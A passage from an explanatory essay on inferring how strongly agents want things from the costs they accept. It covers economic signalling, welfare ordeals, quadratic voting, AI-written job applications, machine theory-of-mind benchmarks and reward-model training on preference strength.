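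*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) similarly recommends checking whether different measures agree and whether a state predicts behavior outside the setting that produced it. Zhou and Ackerman's models failed such a test, while Abels and colleagues' models were consistent across games but not between the preference tests and the games. The result may therefore differ between preferences, even within the same model.

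A model that passed all of these tests would have something that works as a preference, but it might still feel nothing. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that an agent can be motivated to reach a goal without feeling anything pleasant or unpleasant, and that current experiments don't distinguish the two. Failing the tests wouldn't show that a model feels nothing either, because it might have feelings that don't guide its choices in these games. The similarity between mink nervous systems and ours supports inferring that mink have feelings from what they will do to reach a goal. Keeling and colleagues note that language models lack this similarity, which makes the same inference much weaker for them.

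## Costly signals and faked strength of preference

A mink gains nothing by seeming eager to swim, because it doesn't know that anyone is measuring how much it wants to. People often know when others are judging how much they want something, and they may benefit from seeming eager. An applicant who seems enthusiastic is more likely to get the job, and a diner who tips generously may impress his friends.

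Let A be whatever the agent gains from the audience's opinion. Then:

U = R + A − C

If the agent acts, the observer can conclude only that R is greater than C − A, just as when an agent enjoys the effort.

But admiration, unlike enjoyment, depends on what the audience concludes. Suppose the man who climbs to the café brings a friend he hopes to impress. Once she suspects he is showing off, the climb impresses her less, so A falls. He may then look for a steeper hill. To interpret his behavior, she has to consider how he expects her to interpret it.

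### When a signal separates people

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an observer can still learn something from people who want to make an impression. Suppose employers can't tell which workers are able, so they pay more to anyone with a degree. The degree separates able workers from the rest if its benefit B exceeds its cost C for able workers only:

B(able) > C(able) and B(others) < C(others)

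If a degree brings 10 in extra pay, and studying costs able workers 6 and less able workers 12, only the able workers will study. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. If studying cost less able workers 9, everyone would get a degree and employers would learn nothing from it.

In this example, the benefit is the same for everyone and the costs differ. To measure desire, an observer needs everyone to face the same cost, so that only those who want the thing enough will accept it.

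Biologists have used a similar idea to explain why animals trust one another's displays. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap that only a high-quality male can bear. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, the proposal remained contested until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 and concluded that any honest signal of quality must be a handicap.

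Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the principle is wrong and that biologists accepted it anyway. Spence's conditions show why an honest signal need not be wasteful, since it must be too costly for those who would fake it but can cost honest signallers nothing. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* argues that signals stay honest because individuals in different condition face different trade-offs, and that the cost itself does not prove a signal is honest.

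A restaurant can get an honest signal without waste by taking a $20 deposit and returning it to guests who turn up. Someone who means to come loses nothing, while someone who books three such restaurants and chooses between them on the night loses $40. A booking is therefore evidence that the guest intends to come, which an observer who looked only for sacrifices would miss.

### A three-hour queue

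Suppose an organizer gives something away to anyone who will queue for three hours. Ana values it at 10 and Ben values it at 4. Waiting reduces each person's payoff by 2 per hour, or 6 in total. Ana joins the queue because she still gains 4, while Ben stays away because he would lose 2.

Cara also values the item at 4, but her time is worth only 1 an hour. The three-hour wait costs her 3, which is less than 4, so she queues too. An organizer who sees Ana and Cara wait equally long might think they want the item equally, when Ana wants it two and a half times as much.

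Making the queue longer may not help. The table adds Dev, who wants the item as much as Ana but is busier.

| Applicant | Value of the item | Cost of an hour | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 5 hours |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 2 hours |
| Cara | 4 | 1 | 4 hours |
| Dev | 10 | 3 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

A four-and-a-half-hour queue would exclude Cara, but it would also exclude Dev and use up 9 of the 10 that Ana gains. No length of queue admits Dev and excludes Cara. The queue ranks people by value divided by how much they mind an hour of waiting, so the organizer can infer desire from waiting only if he knows how much each person minds it.

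The queue is also wasteful, because Ana's three hours of waiting cost her 6 and benefit nobody. A price of 6 would have kept Ben out just as well, and the organizer would have received the money, though a given sum, like a given wait, matters more to some people than to others.

### Ordeals as a filter

Governments sometimes make people go through something unpleasant to receive a benefit. Economists call these requirements *ordeals*. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care.

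Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued for making welfare applicants go through an ordeal to receive a payment. Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of utility to one person and 10 to another, and the government can't tell them apart. An ordeal that reduces utility by 11 units will deter only the second person. If the government can afford two payments, paying both people produces 110 units. With the ordeal, it can give the second payment to someone else who values it at 100, and the two recipients gain 89 each, or 178 in total.

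This works best if the requirement burdens impostors much more than the people the program is for. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, poor households receive $5,000 in cash and spend $2,000 of their income on basic housing. Some recipients are impostors who secretly have another $9,000 and live somewhere better. If the government instead provides $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of basic housing, the change costs honest people nothing, like the restaurant's deposit, but makes the aid less attractive to impostors.

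A filter can also burden the wrong person. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home. Medicaid would cover her care only in a hospital, until President Reagan had the requirement waived for her.

In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested a mild ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages. The government was expanding a program that paid very poor households about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, chosen at random, officials listed households that might qualify, visited them, and enrolled those that passed a test based on their possessions. In the other half, households had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the same test. They gave up at most about half a day's work to apply, with a few kilometers of travel and a few hours of waiting.

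In villages where households had to apply, recipients consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages, so the money went to poorer people. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive it. But only about 60% of the very poor applied, so the application requirement still excluded many of the people the program was meant to reach.

The households that applied didn't necessarily want the money more. The possessions test was imprecise, so the very poorest rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, and households well above the limit still had a 5% to 10% chance. The payments add up to $780, so applying was worth up to about $312 to a household with a 40% chance and $39 to one with a 5% chance. If the trip cost each of them the equivalent of $50, only the poorer one would go, even if both valued a dollar equally. In Alatas and colleagues' model, most of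 the effect comes from richer households expecting to fail. An observer who ignored those expectations would wrongly conclude that richer households wanted the money less.

This also explains why a harder ordeal didn't work better. When the researchers moved the registration site farther away, applications fell about equally among rich and poor. A 2013 draft of the paper reports that requiring both spouses to attend didn't improve selection either. Richer people may have better transport. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, another version of the study, also points out that an hour of waiting costs the rich more money but may reduce the utility of the poor by more.

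### Rationed signals

An agent can also show how much it values a goal by giving up another option. New doctors in the United States apply to so many specialist training programs that the programs struggle to tell who is really interested. *The Society of Academic Urology* describes a scheme that began in the 2021–2022 cycle, in which each urology applicant could send a *preference signal* to five programs. A signal costs no money, but sending one leaves the applicant with one fewer for other programs. Everyone gets the same number, so rich applicants can't buy more.

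A program that receives one of an applicant's five signals learns that it is probably among her favorites, but not how disappointed she would be to go elsewhere. Urology later raised the number to 30, which makes each signal less informative. Dermatology gives applicants 3 gold signals and 25 silver ones, so they can express two levels of interest.

Applicants also have reason to send signals where they will help most. According to *Inaugural year of preference signaling in im subspecialty fellowships*, a quarter of programs in hematology and oncology reported reading only applications that came with a signal. An applicant may therefore signal a program that is likely to accept her instead of one she likes better. *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape* warns that applicants without good advice may misjudge their chances and skip programs as a result. As in Indonesia, the signal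 reflects both how much the applicant wants the program and how likely she thinks she is to get in.

### Quadratic voting

Ordinary votes don't show how much people care. Someone who slightly prefers a new playground and someone who desperately wants one each cast a single vote. The economist Glen Weyl proposed *quadratic voting*, in which people can buy extra votes at a rising price. Buying v votes costs:

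cost = v²

One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Suppose each extra vote for the playground is worth 10 credits to Ana and 4 to Ben. Ana's fifth vote adds 9 to her bill and her sixth would add 11, so she stops at five. Ben's second vote adds 3 and his third would add 5, so he stops at two. Their votes are in the same ratio as their values, 5 to 2.

When v votes cost v² credits, one more vote costs about 2v credits, so people buy votes in proportion to what a vote is worth to them. At a flat price of 3 credits a vote, both voters would instead keep buying until they ran out of credits.

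A vote's value to a voter depends on how much she cares about the outcome and how likely she thinks one more vote is to change it. If Ben thinks the result will be very close and Ana thinks it is settled, he may cast more votes than she does even though he cares less.

Ana's five votes cost her 25 credits. If she colludes with four friends who don't care about the playground, and each of the five casts one vote for it, the votes cost only 5 credits in total. In general, spreading v votes evenly over n people cuts the total cost from v² to v²/n. A person who can register under several names can do the same alone.

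If votes cost real money, someone who values a dollar half as much as another person will buy twice as many votes for an equally strong desire. Organizers can instead give everyone the same number of credits to spend only on votes. But then voters give up only influence over other issues. With 100 credits, someone with a mild interest in the playground and no interest in anything else on the ballot will cast ten votes for it, the most anyone can cast. The votes show how one person ranks and weighs the issues, but we can't use them to compare the desires of two people.

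### When a machine writes the letter

A tailored cover letter used to take time to write, so sending one was evidence that the applicant wanted the job. Suppose a job is worth 10 to one applicant and 4 to another, and writing a good letter costs 6. Only the first applicant writes one. If an AI tool cuts the cost to 0.5, both send a good letter, and the employer can't tell from the letters who wants the job more.

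In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this change on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024, and used a language model to score how closely proposals were tailored to the job. To put a price on tailoring, they divided its effect on hiring by the effect of a worker's asking price, much as in the toll road example.

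Before ChatGPT, one extra standard deviation of tailoring helped a worker as much as lowering her price by $25.67. From late March 2024, it helped as much as lowering her price by $14.85, a fall of 42%. Because the scores had also become more spread out, the value of each point on the 18-point scale fell further, by nearly two thirds, from about $9.20 to $3.30.

Employers had good reason to lose interest in tailored proposals. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application sent more tailored proposals, and among those hired, workers with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterward, tailoring no longer predicted the rating. When workers used the site's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer sent less tailored proposals. Time spent on the application still predicted a good rating almost as well as before, but employers couldn't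 see how long a worker had spent.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. In that simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This case is more extreme than the one they measured, since employers still valued tailoring somewhat in 2024.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at the launch of the site's writing tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million bids. The November 2026 revision reports that the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. A keen worker who still writes her own letter therefore gets less credit for it. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores instead, but overall hiring didn't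 change noticeably.

Both studies cover the same website, where employers seem to have treated tailoring mainly as a sign of ability. But a letter also loses its value as evidence that the applicant wants the job if each one takes only a click to produce.

The effect seems to extend to other settings, though its size and even its direction vary. In experiments run in 2023 for *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), 343 people wrote job or business pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. They wrote each pitch first without ChatGPT and then with it. Evaluators' errors in judging who had real experience were 4% to 9% larger when the writers had ChatGPT. But for writers from non-English-speaking countries, evaluators became more accurate, because ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts'. This fits Spence's conditions, which here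 depend on the difference between experts and non-experts, since a tool that makes signals easier for everyone to produce can still widen that difference.

Admissions essays bear more directly on desire, since applicants often have to explain in them why they want to come. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written, although the program forbade it.

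AI improved the essays, but using it seems to have counted against applicants. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other details. Shown an AI-written essay and a human one, admissions staff would correctly identify which was which about 70% of the time. They may have taken a polished, machine-written essay as a sign of low interest, or they may have punished rule-breaking. The study can't separate these motives.

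A similar reversal has occurred in science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication for human-written papers, but a lower chance for papers written with AI help.

Employers who stop trusting cover letters may rely on applicants' records, as they did on Freelancer.com. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a firm that relies on records may reject inexperienced people who would have suited the job. A record also shows little about how much someone wants this particular job, so a newcomer whose main advantage is enthusiasm has no good way to show it.

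### Making it harder to fake

The simplest remedy is to observe choices that the agent believes are private. Suppose the man with the admiring friend will climb hills that cost up to 5 when she is there, but only up to 3 when he is alone. Then the café is worth 3 to him, and her admiration is worth 2. The phone records that economists use to count park visits have this advantage, because people rarely visit a park to influence those records. But this remedy requires the agent to believe that nobody is watching, so it doesn't work for the many signals, such as job applications, that people send only for others to see.

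Another remedy is to choose costs that the agent can't hand to a machine or another person. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) cites reports of a publication that takes pitches only by phone and of colleges that are turning to oral exams. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that assessments without AI may restore a signal's value. It also describes research in which stronger and weaker applicants chose differently between a human and an AI evaluator, which made the choice informative.

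These signals still take more effort from some people than from others. A phone call is harder for someone with a stammer than for a confident talker, so an editor who judges keenness by who calls will make the same mistake as the organizer who judged Ana and Cara by the queue.

The observer can also arrange payments so that the agent does best by reporting its valuation honestly. In a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964, a person names the most she would pay for an item, and then the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount she named, she buys the item at the drawn price. Otherwise, there is no sale.

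Suppose the item is worth $4 to Ben. If he names $10 to seem keen and the price comes out at $7, he has to pay $7 and loses $3. If he names $2 and the price is $3, he misses a bargain. If he names $4, he buys whenever the price is below $4 and never pays more than the item is worth to him.

This works only if the payment is real and nobody Ben wants to impress hears his answer. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. A small exaggeration costs Ben very little, because the price will rarely fall between his true value and the amount he names. If each extra dollar he names brings him admiration worth 10 cents to him, his best answer is $5.

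The experimenter could draw a random waiting time instead of a price, and ask people for the longest wait they would accept. Ana would say five hours, Cara four, Dev three hours and twenty minutes, and Ben two. All four answers would be truthful, but Cara would still rank above Dev, who wants the item more than twice as much as she does.

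## Machine observers tested on cost and reward

Researchers have built programs that infer what an agent wants from the costs it accepts and refuses, and have compared the programs' predictions with people's. Most of these programs observe animated agents that have no audience to impress, so the programs don't have to account for agents accepting costs to show off.

### From four videos to a prediction

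In 2021 Tianmin Shu and colleagues introduced AGENT, a collection of 3D animations for testing whether programs have abilities found in infants. One of its four parts copies the experiment in which an agent cleared a bigger barrier for one target than for another.

The program first sees four *familiarization videos*. For each of two objects, the agent clears an easier obstacle in one video and gives up at a harder one in another, but it accepts more effort for one object than for the other. The program then sees a test video with the same agent and objects in a new scene. To predict what the agent will do, it has to:

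1. estimate how much effort each obstacle takes;
2. infer what each object is worth to the agent from the obstacles it cleared and refused;
3. estimate the effort of reaching each object in the new scene;
4. work out which object offers more reward minus cost.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two types of test. In the open-floor test, nothing blocks the agent and both objects are equally far away, so only their values matter. In the obstacle test, the preferred object is also easier to reach.

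Each test has an expected ending, in which the agent goes to the object it prefers, and a surprising one, in which it goes to the other. The program rates how surprising each ending is. Its accuracy is the share of tests in which it rates the surprising ending higher, so a program that guesses scores about 0.5.

One measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of an event's probability. The observer in the earlier barrier example gave a 72% chance that the agent would choose target B, so her surprise would be 0.33 if it chose B and 1.27 if it chose A. She would correctly find A more surprising, but so would an observer who gave B a 51% chance. AGENT's accuracy score therefore measures whether a program can tell which object the agent prefers, but not whether it can tell by how much.

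### A planner and a network

Shu and colleagues tested two very different programs. BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, follows the method of inverse planning closely:

1. It rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, which is software that simulates how objects move.
2. It proposes a reward for each object and a cost function based on the force needed to move the agent.
3. For each proposal, it plans the path that an agent with those rewards and costs should take.
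4. It compares the planned paths with the ones in the familiarization videos, and gives more weight to proposals that match them well.
5. It uses those proposals to plan a path through the test scene. The further the agent's actual path is from the planned ones, the higher the surprise rating.

The other program, ToMnet-G, is a neural network with no equation for utility. It learns from many examples to predict an agent's path in a new scene from that agent's earlier behavior. Its surprise rating also depends on how far the agent's actual path is from the predicted one.

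ToMnet-G is based on ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). The original network did learn to connect cost with value. If an agent had taken a long path to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the orange object again from anywhere in a new scene. If an agent had taken a short path to a green object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally go for whatever was nearby. These predictions are sensible, since taking a long path to an object is stronger evidence of wanting it than taking a short one.

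But ToMnet needed 32 million samples to learn to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, a point Mao and colleagues credit to Julian Jara-Ettinger. An infant learning the same way would need about 175,000 labeled demonstrations a day.

### What happened with unfamiliar tests

Shu and colleagues varied which tests the programs saw in training. The table shows the programs' accuracy on the cost–reward part of AGENT. A single person's ratings had an accuracy of 0.87.

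| Tests included in training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| All except the type being tested | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| None from the cost–reward part | 0.75 | 0.92 |

ToMnet-G did slightly better than one person when its training included every type of test, but no better than guessing when the type being tested was left out. The familiarization videos show the agent's preference in the same way in the familiar and unfamiliar types, so a program that had learned to infer value from cost should have handled both. ToMnet-G had apparently learned a shortcut that worked only in the kind of scene it had trained on.

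In the obstacle test, for example, a network can succeed by always predicting that the agent will go to the object that is easier to reach, without inferring which object the agent prefers. But this rule is useless in the open-floor test, where both objects are equally easy to reach.

The same shortcut might explain why ToMnet-G did better when its training included no cost–reward tests. Other parts of AGENT show agents taking efficient paths, so the network could have learned to predict the easier choice. A program that used this rule in the obstacle tests and chose at random in the open-floor tests would get all of the first type right and about half of the second. If the two types were equally common, it would score about 0.75, as ToMnet-G did. The match may be a coincidence, since a program could reach the same overall score in other ways.

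Researchers could rule out the shortcut by gradually making the preferred object harder to reach and recording when the program starts to predict that the agent will settle for the other object. The observer in the barrier example should switch its prediction when reaching target B takes about 1.7 units more effort than reaching target A. A program that had learned only which target the agent prefers would never switch, and one that always predicted the easier choice would switch immediately.

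BIPaCK's scores hardly changed, but it had much less to learn. Shu and colleagues gave it the positions and other details of everything in the scene, and a planner that already weighed reward against cost. Its success shows that inverse planning can solve this task when the program knows the scene and has the right theory of the agent. It doesn't show that a program could discover the theory by watching, or that the theory would work as well for people, who have habits and make mistakes, unlike AGENT's animated agents.

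### Related tests since 2021

Much of the later work tests related abilities. For example, researchers have added trials to AGENT about what an agent can see and what it knows. Another benchmark from 2021, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, has five sets of tasks. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) lists them as efficiency, preference, multiple agents, inaccessible goals and instrumental actions. None of the five tests whether a program can infer an object's value from the effort an agent makes to get it.

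The tasks with inaccessible goals come closest to showing an agent refuse a cost, because the agent has to give up on an object it can't reach. But the agent will turn away from a sealed-off object however much it wants it, so a program can't infer an upper limit on the object's value. The program could infer one if the agent had refused to climb a hill to get the object.

Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling report in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* that their neural network, IRENE, achieved the best results so far on three of that benchmark's five tasks. This is progress on inferring goals and preferences, but it doesn't show whether IRENE would avoid ToMnet-G's failure. Shortcuts also remain a concern. An analysis of ToMnet-N, another descendant of ToMnet, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes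 that the network succeeds mainly by recognizing patterns rather than by inferring mental states.

### Language models that set up the problem

BIPaCK depended on researchers to describe the scene and specify what the agent might want. More recent programs use language models for some of this work.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested such a program on a task much like AGENT's cost–reward part. In 47 animations, an astronaut crosses colored terrain to reach a space station and can pick up care packages on the way. The program has to infer how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package.

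Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that can read text and images, first turns the written instructions into a formal description of the world and of what is unknown about the agent. It then reads each picture square by square to work out where the astronaut went. An inverse planning program uses both to calculate which rewards and costs would best explain the path. The table shows how closely the results correlated with people's average judgments.

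| Program | Rewards | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with inverse planning | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Same formal description, but Gemini gives the answers | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o alone | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI o3 alone | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Gemini did better with inverse planning. When it had to infer the rewards and costs itself, it did poorly even with a formal description of the scene, so reading the pictures wasn't its only difficulty.

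The o3 model judged costs about as well as the full program but was much worse at judging rewards, possibly because an observer can often tell which terrain is hard from which one the astronaut avoids, while judging a package's value also requires working out how much extra effort it took to collect. All these language models are now old, so we can infer little from these results about how well current ones would do alone.

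A high correlation with people's judgments doesn't show that the program gets the size of the rewards right, because doubling all its estimates would leave the correlation unchanged. People's judgments also can't be checked against what the astronaut wanted, because there was no real astronaut.

Because the program reads the instructions, it can account for rules that change what an action costs. In another of Ying and colleagues' tasks, a player in a maze ignores nearby keys and heads for a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, people think the player probably wants gem B, since the nearer keys would be enough to reach the other gems. If a key can open several doors, they think gem A is about as likely as gem B, because the distant key now opens both doors on the way to gem A. The program's answer changed in the same way, while the language models alone still rated gem B more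 likely.

The program needs a lot of help. The researchers had to list the possible actions and give it the size of the grid, and it works only in worlds made of squares. It also had to keep rewriting its formal descriptions until one of them ran.

Chen and colleagues' model of people sharing food also infers both desire and effort, but it works from short stories instead of a grid.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, give the language model a larger role. It generates hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The program then applies Bayes' rule. In one test, a person leaves an open Chinese restaurant to check on a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back. Using GPT-4o, the program gave a 48.4% probability that the person liked Japanese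 food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the probabilities, it gave this ranking a probability of 1.2%.

The program correctly treats the detour, which is a cost, as evidence of a preference. But it infers only how the person ranks the restaurants, not how much farther they would walk for one meal than for another.

### Effort measured from speech

In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) study individual people and treat each person's goal as known. Their data come from 400 older adults in Hong Kong who took a screening test for cognitive disorders. Each person described aloud how they would walk through a supermarket to collect the ingredients for a dish. A language model converted the descriptions into steps on a map.

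The researchers gave everyone a reward of 1 for each item on the list and a cost of 0.02 for each step. Their program estimates η, another name for the choice consistency β, from each person's route. A person with a low η wanders more.

The program also estimates four effort parameters, from how long the person speaks, how many characters the transcript contains, how many turns the conversation takes and how long the pauses last. Each is relative to the number of steps the person describes. For speaking time, the formula is:

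log(expected time) = a + b × log(1 + steps) + θ

The numbers a and b are the same for everyone, and θ is each person's effort parameter. Someone whose θ is 0.69 takes about twice as long to describe a given stretch of the route as someone whose θ is 0.

To check that the program could separate choices from effort, Kang and colleagues simulated two groups with different parameters but similar totals for time, speech and pauses. The program's estimates distinguished the groups almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996, while the totals scored 0.50, no better than chance. The score is the probability of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other. However, the simulated people behaved exactly as the program assumed, and real people may not.

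With real participants, the five parameters were only moderately useful for detecting cognitive disorders, with a score of 0.67 on 68 people whose data the researchers had set aside for testing. Adding them to the screening test's usual total raised its score from 0.63 to 0.71, so they seem to contain some information that the total doesn't.

These effort parameters are not costs in the sense of U = R − C, since someone who talks for twice as long may find the task harder or may just be more talkative. The program also never uses effort to infer how much the person wants to finish the shopping, because it assumes that everyone wants this equally.

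Assuming that an item is worth the same to everyone can make a lack of interest look like inconsistency, since choices alone can't separate the two. To tell them apart, researchers could pay participants and deduct a few cents for each step, varying the amount as with the toll road. They could then estimate how much each person would pay to collect an item.

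## Training AI systems on strength of preference

When developers train language models on human preferences, they usually ask raters to pick the better of two answers to a question. Either pick takes the same effort, as in the earlier choice between an apple and an orange within easy reach, so the pick shows which answer the rater prefers but not how strongly.

### Learning from picks

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method it is named after, RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and use them to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. RLHF is now only one part of training, and in another part developers reward answers that a computer can check.

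The reward model normally uses the logistic rule from earlier sections, here called the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between two answers' scores determines how often raters are predicted to pick the higher-scoring one. But raters usually see each pair only once, so the reward model must estimate the size of the gap from their choices between other, similar answers.

### What the picks leave out

Suppose answer A is worth 1 unit more than answer B to 80 out of 100 raters, and B is worth 9 units more than A to the other 20. On average, B is worth 1 unit more. But if each rater picks once and follows the logistic rule, the 20 can add at most 20 picks for B, however strongly they prefer it. Raters therefore pick A about 58% of the time, and the reward model scores A 0.34 higher than B.

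In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this can matter when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison. If raters' consistency β is 5, every training method has some populations for which the best answer gives people about 2.5 times as much utility, on average, as the answer the method chooses. RLHF can do much worse, especially when developers keep the trained model close to the original. These are worst cases. Averaging utilities also assumes that we can compare one person's utility with another's, and choices alone can't justify that assumption.

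With more than two answers, comparisons can carry a little information about strength of preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model fitted to people who disagree ranks answers by *Borda count*, which depends on how often each answer beats the others. A rater who hates A can therefore lower its score by picking every other answer over it, but her effect depends only on how many answers she prefers to A, not on how much better she thinks they are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the common criticism that Borda count can favor bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

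Picks can mislead a developer even when all the raters agree. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two models on three questions. On one question, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B answers the other two slightly better, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model A is better overall by 99.6, but model B wins two of the three comparisons.

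No training method that uses only picks of the better answer can always choose the best available model. The proof uses two hypothetical developers who agree on which answer to each question is better. One cares more about the first question, where model A does better, and the other cares more about the second, where model B does better. Their picks are identical, so any such method must choose the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model.

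The theorem assumes that people pick without error. Real picks are noisy, and how often people pick an answer is some evidence of how much they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would pick an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone would pick safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The logistic rule would then give the same value to fixing the spelling and to making the advice safe. This is the familiar problem of separating strength of preference from consistency, since people can be very consistent about something that hardly matters to them.

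### Asking how much better

The simplest way to measure strength of preference is to ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. For its Llama 2 models, Meta used a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". It then trained the reward model to score the preferred answer higher, by a larger margin when raters reported a stronger preference. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that this improved accuracy on pairs where one answer was clearly better, but also pushed scores toward extremes.

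Meta dropped the margin when training Llama 3's reward model because the improvement it gave shrank as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This is the best evidence about ratings of preference strength at a large scale. With enough choices between responses, a reward model may be able to learn most of what the ratings would have added.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a smaller project, got better results by using ratings differently. It gave strongly rated comparisons more weight, much as if the model had seen them several times. The resulting reward model scored 92.7 on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 91.5 without the weights. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the same method.

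But benchmarks like this mainly test whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. Like the accuracy score in AGENT, they can miss errors in how much higher the model scores it, so they are a poor test of whether training on strength ratings has worked.

Ratings also have no fixed unit. "Much better" may mean different things to different people, and a rating of 4 doesn't necessarily mean a preference twice as strong as a rating of 2. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They were less consistent when they had originally called an answer "slightly better", so the ratings carried some information about strength.

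### Asking what the better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for amounts of money instead. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments. For each pair, a labeler picked the better answer and stated the most she would be happy to spend to get it rather than the worse one. In some cases, she instead compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers said that giving these values took roughly 6% to 10% longer than picking alone.

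In one case, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", and the labeler valued a proper answer at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the labeler valued the more formal one at only 0.13 more.

The researchers then adapted *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains the language model on picks without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score r depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Their version, CDPO (the C is for "cardinal"), tries to make the gap between two scores equal the stated payment w:

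error = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

At the start of training, when all the scores are equal, an improvement worth 100 gets 500 times as much weight in the model's update as one worth 0.2, whereas ordinary DPO weights the two equally.

Whitfill and Slocum proved that, with enough data, training a reward model on such payments and then maximizing its scores would always find the best available model. The proof assumes that payments are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeler. If each extra dollar is worth more to her as she spends more, a fix she would pay $100 for is worth more to her than a hundred fixes she would pay $1 each for, and the method will undervalue it.

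In the first experiment, labelers judged answers to three questions and then said which of two models they preferred overall. CDPO favored the right model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. This is direct evidence that the payments add useful information. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of the setup and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

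The second experiment used a reward model instead of human labelers. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, but its training data contained the exact differences in reward, which no human labeler could provide.

The third used the labelers' real judgments to train Mistral-7B, a small language model.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the answer the labeler preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
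| Same, giving more weight to larger payments | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the better answer differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where it differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO agreed with the labelers about as often as DPO did, but it did better on the differences they cared about more and worse on style. We would expect this pattern if CDPO had learned which improvements matter. But the gains are small, and the researchers give no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on how closely the trained model has to stay to the original. With a looser limit, CDPO favored the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a tighter limit, both favored it only 34% of the time.

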